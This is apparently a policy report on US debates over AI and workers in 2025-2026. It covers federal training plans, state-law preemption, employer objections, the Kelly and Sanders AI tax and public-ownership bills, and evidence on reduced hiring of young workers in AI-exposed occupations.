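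Competition with China is the administration's other main argument. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists it among the reasons Trump embraced AI so readily, along with the stock market, the scale of the construction and the attention of technology executives. The argument is strongest against rules that would slow the building of models or data centers. A rule requiring warehouses to tell pickers what their scanners record would slow neither. It might delay adoption a little if managers put off buying software until they had worked out what to disclose. The administration could fairly count that as a drawback, though it has not said how large it would be.

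The Swedish magazine Arbetsvärlden reported in October 2026 that Trump dismisses warnings like Liz Shuler's about jobs as "en bluff", probably a translation of "hoax". He did use that word in a series of social media posts about AI on September 14, but ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as applying it to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity". He was responding to technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked for more government oversight. He is not known to have called job losses a hoax. He came closest in the GB News interview, where he predicted that the gains would outweigh the harm.

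One of Trump's September posts bears on the Kelly–Fitzpatrick letter's earlier request for worker-centered guardrails. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He didn't mention workplaces, but if he thinks this about the most advanced systems, he is unlikely to want formal limits on scheduling software.

### Training in place of rules

The Action Plan's main section on workers gives tasks to federal agencies and almost none to employers. The departments of Labor, Education and Commerce and the National Science Foundation are to make AI skills a core aim of the education and job training they already fund. The Treasury is to clarify that workers often owe no income tax on AI courses their employers pay for. Government statisticians are to use data they already collect to study AI's effects on hiring, displacement and wages. HR Dive, a trade publication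 for personnel managers, noted that the plan also suggests the Labor Department look for ways to encourage employers to retrain their current staff.

The plan offers "rapid retraining" to people who lose their jobs, which the Labor Department would fund from its available discretionary money. It also calls for states to use their Rapid Response funds earlier. These funds normally pay for help when a company announces layoffs. A state could, for example, train insurance adjusters while they were still employed if it had reason to think software would soon take over their work.

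This comes fairly close to the AFL-CIO's demand for early help. But to help early, the state has to find out in time what employers intend to automate, and the plan doesn't require them to tell anyone. It also doesn't promise new money. Its pilot projects rely on "existing authorities", and a White House plan can't appropriate funds, so any large retraining effort would need Congress to fund it.

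The Labor Department has since announced, in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025), that an AI Workforce Hub would open in January 2026. According to the government's page *AI Workforce Hub*, the hub is to combine public and private data on how AI changes productivity, the demand for skills and workers' experience of their jobs. Kelly has also asked for better data of this kind.

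The department also published an AI Literacy Framework. AI literacy means roughly knowing what the tools can do, how to use them and when not to trust them. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology company's blog, the department began offering a free AI literacy course by text message around March 2026. Such a course is cheap, reaches people on any phone and could help someone who has never tried a chatbot, but it seems unlikely to prepare an adjuster for another occupation.

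Apprenticeships are the more substantial program. Keith Sonderling, then the deputy labor secretary, described the Labor Department's plans in *One year of delivering for the American worker*, a post marking his first year in the job. The department would add AI literacy to apprenticeships in every occupation, create more apprenticeships for people who build or manage AI, and expand those for electricians, air-conditioning technicians and others who work on data centers. Trump has set a target of one million active apprentices across all fields.

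The AFL-CIO also favors registered apprenticeships, and the two sides could probably agree on many individual programs, but they disagree about who should run them. The federation wants unions and employers to run them jointly, while Sonderling wrote of "slashing red tape", paying states and employers for results, and matching training to the skills employers seek.

In March 2026 the White House returned to the subject in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which makes three workforce proposals. It recommends that Congress make sure existing education, training and apprenticeship programs include AI, and fund more research on how AI shifts tasks within jobs. It also recommends that Congress help land-grant universities, the public institutions that have long run farm advice services and youth programs, offer technical assistance and teach young people about AI.

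The framework specifies "non-regulatory methods" for the training. An analysis summarized by PYMNTS, a financial news site, called this lip service to workers. That seems too harsh on the research proposal, since nobody can design good retraining without knowing which tasks are disappearing. But none of the three proposals would change what an employer may do. A worker could finish every course and still have no way to learn why software had marked her down, or to challenge the result.

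### Sonderling's views and the reliance on existing law

Sonderling now runs the Labor Department, which would have to carry out most of what Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked for. The Senate confirmed him as secretary 47 to 41 on September 30, 2026 (Freking, 2026, *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*). Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose committee handled the nomination, expected him to "help workers navigate AI-driven changes in the workforce". Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, feared that he would weaken overtime protections and undercut unions.

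Sonderling called AI "a new frontier of opportunity for workers", and wrote that to realize its potential the country must lead the field, keep workers at the center and stay adaptable. The phrase about keeping workers at the center resembles the language of the April letter, but he explains it as teaching people to use AI well. He doesn't mention bargaining, notice or a right of appeal.

Sonderling also knows the law on automated hiring unusually well. He served on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), where he often argued that discrimination law already applied to employers' algorithms. That is correct, because the law bars employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, even if they use a program they bought to do it.

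More broadly, the March framework says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Under the framework, Congress would instead work through existing regulators that know their industries and through standards that industry develops. This makes practical sense because an agency that has inspected hospitals for decades will probably judge a hospital's software better than a new office of AI specialists would.

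However, existing law can cover abuses only if somebody enforces it, and the administration has reduced enforcement where algorithms cause the most trouble. Discrimination law forbids deliberate exclusion as well as disparate impact, the legal term for practices that screen out a protected group without good reason, even unintentionally. A hiring program that favors applicants with no gaps in their employment history may reject many women who took time off to raise children, even though its designers never thought about sex. In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Rejected applicants can still sue, but at their own expense.

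Existing law also barely covers several things the AFL-CIO wants, such as explanations and appeals, so regulators have little to enforce there. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cited lawyers who noted that the Action Plan doesn't mention discrimination, pay or other legal problems AI can cause at work, a departure from the Biden administration's approach.

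Trump's later orders have dealt mainly with risks other than those to workers. He revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office, and according to ABC News he did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the new order's main measure, a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Early access may help officials find security risks in a model, but it does not help workers whose employers use the finished product to rank them.

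### The dispute over state laws

The federal government has declined to write rules for AI at work, so states have begun to write their own. Illinois, for example, has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. The administration regards the growing number of different state laws as a burden on innovation and wants federal law to override many of them, which is known as preemption. A president can't preempt state laws alone, but Congress can by passing a statute.

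The first attempt was in Congress, where the House passed a budget bill in 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The administration supported the idea of a moratorium, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and the budget became law without it.

Three weeks after the vote, the White House published its Action Plan, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Government Technology's coverage of the plan quoted a letter whose signers replied that federal action "must not come at the expense of states' constitutional authority to protect their residents".

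On December 11, 2025, Trump went further with an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The *AI Policy Framework* from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a large association of personnel managers, says the order directed agencies to identify burdensome state laws, challenge them in court and prepare national standards. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. It also set up a task force under the attorney general to bring the lawsuits. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the task force was running by January 9, but that by late March the Commerce Department had not released its list, which was due on March 11.

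The order also asked for proposals for a federal law, which led to the March framework, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. The administration was again asking Congress to act, but its request was narrower. The framework would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their general police powers, control of zoning and rules for their own use of AI. States would have less room to regulate how companies develop models or to hold developers liable when somebody else uses an AI system to break the law.

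How much of this would affect workers depends on what counts as an undue burden, which the framework does not settle. States have traditionally used their police powers to regulate working conditions, so Illinois could argue that its notice rule is ordinary employment law, even though it mentions AI. An employer could reply that a duty that arises only when a company uses AI is the kind of rule Congress meant to remove. The liability proposal is clearer, and it conflicts directly with the AFL-CIO principles. If a warehouse used a scheduling program to punish union supporters, the federation would want the vendor to share the penalty where it was at fault. The White House proposal would make it harder for a state to penalize the vendor at all.

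The unions and their allies, who want federal law to set only a minimum, object that preemption would take away protections without replacing them. The administration answers that AI development crosses state lines by nature, that it affects national security, and that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down. This argument has some merit, since a retailer with stores in thirty states would much rather write one notice to its employees than thirty. But a single national rule requiring notice and an appeal would solve the retailer's problem equally well, and the March framework doesn't propose one. The argument for uniformity therefore supports replacing state standards with a federal one, but not going without a standard altogether.

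The White House hoped for legislation within a few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outside observers doubted it would pass that soon. In *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, wrote that workforce training might pass more quickly than preemption, which divides the parties, but that nothing was certain in an election year. On the day the framework appeared, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and four colleagues introduced a bill to repeal the December order and block any moratorium on state AI laws.

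Republicans are also divided. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who also wants to limit state regulation, published a 291-page draft two days before the framework. According to Crossan and colleagues, it would require companies to report AI's effects on jobs and would impose new duties and liability on AI developers. An executive order can start lawsuits and steer grants, but employers must still follow state AI laws that the administration says they should not have to follow, until a court blocks those laws or Congress overrides them.

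### The employers' case

Business groups welcomed the Action Plan in endorsements collected by the White House and archived by the American Presidency Project. The Business Roundtable, a group of large-company chief executives, praised the plan's investment in workforce development and its "clear frameworks that empower US businesses to accelerate AI innovation and adoption". Such statements show that large employers like the direction of policy, but they contain little argument about notice, consent or human review.

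Employers, whose personnel managers deal with the problem more directly, want the government to do more on training. After the March framework came out, SHRM said it supported the White House's approach of speeding up innovation, widening access and preparing the workforce. The CHRO Association, which represents the heads of personnel at nearly 400 large employers, welcomed the Labor Department's literacy framework. In *AI Literacy Is a Workforce Policy Imperative*, the association treats it as settled that AI is changing work and asks whether national training policy can keep up.

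SHRM also responded mildly to the AFL-CIO principles when the federation launched them. Its summary for members describes them as guidance that would protect workers' rights "while supporting organizational efficiency". The summary covers surveillance, human oversight, retraining and involving workers in introducing AI. It omits collective bargaining, as well as the opt-in consent and financial penalties that would cost employers most. A personnel manager who read only this summary could agree with nearly all of it. Employers disagree with the unions mainly about whether these practices should be compulsory.

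They want flexibility because the technology changes quickly. A vendor may update a scheduling program every month, and if each update required fresh notice, testing and negotiation, the company would still be discussing one version when the next arrived. A law that described the tools of 2026 in detail might also fit those of 2028 badly. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules. This is a serious objection to detailed procedures but a much weaker one to a simple right of appeal, because a rule that a person must reconsider a contested dismissal doesn't go out of date when the software changes.

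Another argument against new rules is their cost, which varies widely from rule to rule. Telling workers about a monitoring system costs little once a company has decided which of its programs count. That decision can be difficult, because a broad definition of automated tools might include a spreadsheet that sorts job applicants by experience. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's version of the No Robot Bosses Act in October 2025, one reason he gave was that its notice requirements would burden businesses using even harmless tools. Newsom is a Democrat who has signed other AI rules, so the concern is evidently not limited to employers and Republicans.

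Requiring workers' consent could be more expensive. If a dozen of a warehouse's 300 pickers refused to carry scanners that recorded their movements, the company would need a second way to track their orders. Human review costs more as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a large employer's software rejects 48,000 job applications a year. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take 8,000 hours, the work of about four full-time employees. A company of that size could afford them, but it would lose part of the savings it bought the software to achieve. Reviewing only the rejections that applicants appeal would cost far less.

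Employers also point out that they already face liability for much of what unions fear. They are subject to discrimination law, and the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. A separate AI law might make a company answer to two agencies, under two definitions, for the same injury.

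The clause can sometimes be used even against a dangerous pace of work. In 2023 federal inspectors used it to cite several Amazon warehouses where employees risked back injuries, partly because of how often they had to lift packages. Amazon settled with the government at the end of 2024 and agreed to safety measures. Existing law therefore covered the problem, but enforcement depended on an inspection, and the settlement came nearly two years after the first citations. A picker hurt by the pace in the meantime could not sue Amazon under the clause.

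Some business leaders want the government to go beyond training. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in March 2026 that the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, had called for active government intervention on job displacement from AI. Employers have been much less willing to want the government involved in whether workers who keep their jobs should be able to question the software that manages them.

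## The case for going further than the principles

Even if the warehouse followed every rule the AFL-CIO proposes, the 40 pickers its software replaced would still lose their jobs. An appeal would not help them, because nobody made a mistake. The owners and the software vendor would keep the savings.

Collective bargaining has a similar weakness. A strike hurts an employer by stopping work, so a union has much less leverage if machines do most of that work. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank, considers the extreme possibility that AI could make most people "economically obsolete". It argues that Congress could use its taxing power to spread AI's gains more fairly, charge for particular harms, or acquire a public stake in AI companies.

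Public budgets are another reason to tax AI. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. An insurance adjuster who earns $70,000 and her employer together pay about $10,700 a year in payroll taxes. If software replaces her, the government loses that money. The company that made the software may owe no corporate income tax, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable. The government would then have less revenue just as more people needed its help.

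Some AI executives accept much of this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned of "extreme levels of inequality" and called for policy action, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Kelly and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, have made very different proposals for who should pay.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Kelly first described the fund in his September 2025 roadmap, *AI for America*. Leading AI companies would pay into a federal trust fund, and Kelly suggested that their payments could depend on factors such as use of power, water and land, profits from AI-powered advertising tools, and AI windfalls. He set no rates and called the list a starting point. The fund's spending would be mandatory, so it would continue without a yearly vote in Congress. Kelly had reason to want this because he considered Trade Adjustment Assistance,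 the federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, often too small and too slow.

He turned the idea into a bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, on September 24, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would tax the largest technology companies on their digital advertising revenue and on AI use, measured by the data generated, and would tax AI firms on their "excess profits". The Treasury would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time.

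Press accounts do not give the tax rates. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, praised the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals", so the bill presumably specifies them. Kelly's office did not immediately answer Roll Call's question about how much the taxes would raise each year. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether the fund could pay for what Kelly promises.

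The most concrete promise is higher unemployment benefits, replacing at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. A picker who earned $800 a week would get at least $600 a week, or $15,600 in total. State programs are commonly designed to replace about half of previous wages, up to a cap, and some stop after 12 weeks. The initial $30 billion would cover the full benefit for about 1.9 million such workers if the fund paid for nothing else. But the fund would also support small businesses and entrepreneurs, and pay people to do public service that leads to jobs in which human judgment and physical presence matter. These programs could help an adjuster whose occupation is disappearing more than six months of larger checks.

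A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. In the roadmap, Kelly wanted to insulate the fund from short-term political and business pressure. He also wanted it to pay for energy and water infrastructure, but Roll Call's account of the bill focuses on workers.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, former Microsoft president Jon Shirley and the leaders of two Arizona union locals, in addition to the national union leaders who had backed the bill. The bill had no co-sponsors on September 25, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

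Neither Fitzpatrick nor any other Republican in Congress is known to support the bill. As a House member, Fitzpatrick could not co-sponsor a Senate bill, but he could have introduced a House version. The advertising tax would be especially hard for many Republicans to accept. In June, Republicans Ron Estes of Kansas and Darin LaHood of Illinois proposed a resolution against foreign digital services taxes, which fall on large technology companies' gross revenue. Ripon Advance's *Estes, LaHood denounce digital services taxes in new bipartisan resolution* (2026) quotes Estes as saying that such taxes also hurt small businesses and consumers. That complaint about costs would apply to an American tax too, although his complaint about discrimination against American companies would not.

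### How the bill differs from the April letter

In April, Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked the president to influence how employers introduce and use AI. Under the bill, Congress would instead tax technology companies and give workers money, training and paid service jobs. A picker with a wrongful warning on her record would need what the letter requests, but the bill would do more for one whose job no longer exists.

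Kelly's roadmap contained both approaches. It called for a larger safety net, union involvement in how employers use AI, and protection from "intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management". He seems to have put the workplace measures in the letter with Fitzpatrick, a Republican, and kept the taxes for his own bill. His tone changed too. Two days before introducing the bill, Kelly criticized Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson on the Senate floor for not taking AI's dangers seriously, as Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a* (2026) reported.

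Neither the letter nor the bill would charge the employer that dismisses people. If an insurer replaced half of its adjusters, it would pay for the Horizon Fund only indirectly, through any taxes its software vendor passed on. Ramzanali's list includes charges on employers, such as a layoff tax. He also cites a poll by Working Families Power, an advocacy group, in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI". The poll is better evidence of support for a layoff tax than for Kelly's bill.

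### Objections to Kelly's taxes

Free-market critics object to singling out one industry. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, a commentary on the 2025 roadmap, notes that AI companies already pay taxes like any other business and calls the fund "targeted redistribution". It argues that if the levy grew too large and paid for poor programs, the companies would have less to spend on research. But it concedes that there is a precedent in the Universal Service Fund, through which telecommunications companies subsidize rural telephone and broadband service. By Ramzanali's figures, five of the technology companies that profit from AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, which weakens the point about existing taxes.

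Kelly's choice of what to tax is harder to defend. A tax on excess profits would collect nothing from a developer that makes no profit. An advertising tax would collect a lot from Google and Meta, but they would sell advertising even if AI never replaced another worker. Only the tax on AI use is closely tied to the technology, and it depends on finding a sensible unit of use. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, objected that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

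A ten-kilobyte unit holds about 1,700 words of plain English. A two-megabyte picture for a birthday card would count as 200 units. A program that ran for an hour on an insurance claim and returned only "deny" would produce a tiny fraction of one unit, though it had done an adjuster's work. A tax that counted output this way would fall heavily on images and video and hardly at all on the decisions that replace office workers. Congress could choose a better unit, such as computing time, but that would also tax a company that uses a lot of computing to discover a drug without displacing anyone.

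Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. Kelly mainly wants revenue, but a tax on AI use also discourages that use. The Bloomberg Tax editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) calls slowing displacement this way an attempt "to hold back the tide". Raising revenue conflicts with slowing displacement, because a tax high enough to keep many adjusters employed would leave less AI use to tax. A low rate would avoid most of this problem but raise less for the people who lose their jobs anyway.

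No one knows how much money will be needed, either. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower and simpler taxes, argues against tailoring tax policy to a technology whose economic effects could vary so widely. A House bill tries to deal with this uncertainty by taxing tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Waiting for mass unemployment avoids taxing companies for harm that never comes, but it does little for the first few hundred thousand people who lose their jobs.

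Robb criticizes Kelly's roadmap in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, but allows that a larger safety net could be appropriate if AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them. He is more disturbed by the proposal that companies consult workers and unions before adopting AI, because he expects the largest gains to come from ordinary businesses using the technology. A critic like Robb might well find the April letter worse than a modest fund.

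### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Sanders would give the public part ownership of the companies. He introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It had no co-sponsors in late September. A sovereign wealth fund is a government's investment fund. Alaska's, built from the state's oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

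According to Sanders's summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, photographs and conversations, so everyone should share the proceeds. Sanders would pay everyone the same amount, whether or not they have published anything. The AFL-CIO makes the same complaint but draws a narrower conclusion, that developers should pay the people whose creative work they use.

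The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company to pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A $1 trillion company that does only AI business and has 1 billion shares would have to give the Treasury another billion, since half a billion would leave the government with only a third of the company.

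Issuing shares for nothing doesn't change the company's assets, so we can assume it is still worth $1 trillion. Each of the 2 billion shares is then worth $500. The government has shares worth $500 billion, and the earlier owners have together lost $500 billion. The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. The table excludes those costs and divides the payout among 340 million residents, with share prices held flat during the year.

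| Case | Value of companies | Public half | Annual payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical company | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $25 billion | $74 |
| The same company after a 20% fall | $800 billion | $400 billion | $20 billion | $59 |
| All qualifying companies, using Sanders's estimate of a $7 trillion fund | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

The arithmetic behind Sanders's promise of more than $1,000 a person is therefore correct, but the fund would hold shares rather than cash. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares, so much of the money would have to come from company dividends. For the fund to receive $25 billion, the hypothetical company would have to pay out $50 billion, because other shareholders would get half. If investors valued the company at 40 times its annual profit, it would earn only $25 billion a year.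 The fund could choose to sell shares, but the public would then gradually lose its shareholder votes. Congress would also have to appropriate the money and decide how much to pay out directly and how much to spend on programs such as health care and housing.

The votes matter to Sanders as much as the money. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors. One commissioner would represent labor. Shareholders could not sue the directors for putting workers' welfare ahead of profit. Sanders said that board members could try to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job loss, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. But an insurer that replaces its adjusters with AI software would usually not be an AI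 company, so the fund would have no vote there and could only press the vendor not to sell the software.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create "an entirely new regulatory regime" for the industry. The effect on investment may be a greater problem. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number. If the trillion-dollar company raised $10 billion from new investors, it would be worth $1.01 trillion and the government's half would rise by $5 billion. The new investors' shares would be worth the $10 billion they paid, so the older private shareholders would lose $5 billion. Companies that are not yet profitable depend on outside money, which this rule would make very expensive. Shareholders would probably also argue in court that the levy takes their property without the compensation the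 Constitution requires.

A public stake also has some appeal on the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) called the bill a "supercharged version" of what members of the Trump administration were already discussing. A small stake bought by the government would avoid most of the damage to investment but pay the public much less.

### What counts as an AI company

Sanders's bill needs a precise definition of the companies it covers, because a company would lose half its equity if it were just over the threshold and none if it were just under. The bill covers AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, and models whose developers used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train them. The test for models is fairly clear, and the Treasury would adjust it each year as training methods improve. The robotics test covers machines that use AI to work partly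 on their own for commercial purposes, so a tractor maker that sold $300 million worth of self-steering tractors could qualify.

Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from any others, so that the fund received shares only in the AI business. That might be possible for a tractor maker with a distinct robotics division, but it would be much harder for Google, which uses the same models and data centers for search, advertising and the AI services it sells. The narrower the AI company Google split off, the smaller the public's share would be.

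Other proposals have the same problem. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes a plan by Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, to charge a "fraction of a cent" for AI use without saying what fraction. His campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. The Tax Foundation warned that separate proposals to limit tax breaks for data centers would draw "arbitrary lines" between companies and might drive investment abroad. Every tax draws some arbitrary lines, but badly drawn ones do more harm when the levy is larger. A company wrongly covered by Kelly's bill would owe some extra tax, while under Sanders's bill it would lose half its equity.

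### Unions that disagree about working with AI companies

Kelly and Sanders both assume that AI companies will keep growing and that workers should get more of the proceeds. Some union members would rather resist the technology. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that union leaders who embrace AI were facing opposition from rank-and-file workers. Some in the movement think the change can be managed through regulation and may even create jobs, while others expect mainly job losses.

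Unions have gone well beyond talking to the companies. The AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft in December 2023 to bring workers' views into AI development. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an AI training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A teacher could reasonably object that a union funded by these companies will find it awkward to tell a school district to reject their products, and that training teachers to use chatbots enlarges the market for them.

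Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, gave the leaders' general answer when she endorsed Kelly's bill, saying that "innovation and safety are not opposing concepts" and that technology needs law and regulation to benefit working people. On this view, a union that refuses to deal with AI companies gives up its chance to influence products that employers will buy anyway. The argument has some force because union contracts don't bind software vendors. It would be more convincing with an example of a company that changed or withheld a product because its union partner objected.

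Other unions want to slow the industry down. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced in March 2026. The bill would pause data center construction until federal safeguards are in place. The professors' association is affiliated with Weingarten's union, so unions disagree internally as well as with each other.

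A pause would put pressure on companies that need more computing power and might persuade them to accept rules they now oppose. But it would not affect the quota software already running in warehouses, and electricians and other construction workers would lose jobs immediately. If Congress failed to agree on safeguards, the pause could last for years. A long pause would also work against Sanders's other bill, because it would probably lower the value of the shares that would fund his proposed payments to the public.

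## Evidence on whether AI is costing workers jobs and pay

Kelly and Fitzpatrick warned Trump that automated systems could displace workers, a concern MeriTalk described as one about "labor rights and workforce stability". Trump expects AI to create millions of jobs. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, makes a fuller case for his side. It says that mass job losses have not materialized and that any net effect on employment so far is probably positive. It also calls for the Labor Department to track AI's effects better, as Kelly does.

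Most research on total employment supports the think tank. But several studies find that employers have cut back on hiring young people for the kinds of work AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that cutback AI has caused.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The most quoted numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs and the reasons employers give for them. BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025) reports that employers cited AI for 54,694 of the 1,170,821 cuts they announced through November 2025, less than 5%. In March 2026, they cited AI for 25% of that month's cuts, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. CME Group (2026) reports that AI was the leading reason in May, cited for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, about 40%.

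Employers announced 43% fewer job cuts in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, largely because the federal government's mass layoffs had raised the total in early 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that without those layoffs, 2026 was closely following the pattern of 2025. Employers therefore blamed AI for a much larger share of cuts while the private total changed little. AI may have replaced other causes, but some employers have probably relabeled cuts they would have made anyway, because they would rather tell investors about AI than admit they hired too many people in 2021.

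The count can also miss effects of AI, because employers don't announce jobs they decide not to create. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that personnel executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and in hiring that companies avoid.

Surveying workers doesn't solve this problem. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of the US labor force would be roughly 5 million people, but the survey figure is based on fewer than 40 respondents. Those respondents may not know why their employers dismissed them, and an applicant who never got an interview can't know whether the job was automated.

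Timing is another difficulty. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and just after a hiring boom at technology companies. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) shows that employment in tech, where about a tenth of young college graduates work, grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. A simple comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT would therefore mix the effects of AI with those of higher interest rates and the end of the boom.

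Economists compare occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Insurance adjusters score high and roofers low, so if employment falls among adjusters but not roofers, AI becomes a more plausible cause. But many employers have been slow to adopt AI, and exposure doesn't account for this, so adjusters count as exposed even if their company has never had them use it.

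### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which updates a paper they first published in August 2025. They use monthly records through June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three, separately for each age range.

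Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

The decline happened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs didn't leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Reduced hiring is enough to shrink the group quickly, because almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 was over 25 by June 2026.

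Total employment can stay healthy despite this. As an example, we can apply the changes in the payroll data to 10,000 workers. We assume that 900 of them are aged 22 to 25, since that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample.

| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed occupations | 513 | 457 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed occupations | 387 | 426 | +10% |
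| All other ages | 9,100 | 9,717 | +7% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,600 | +6% |

If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, 564 young people would hold them instead of 457. The missing 107 jobs are a serious loss to people leaving college, but they equal about 1% of the whole workforce, and no employer in the example had to dismiss anyone. Job growth elsewhere is several times larger than this loss, so an official who looked only at the bottom row would see nothing wrong.

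Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and it hardly changes when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They also used records of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the model. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second, a pattern that a rise in interest rates would not obviously produce.

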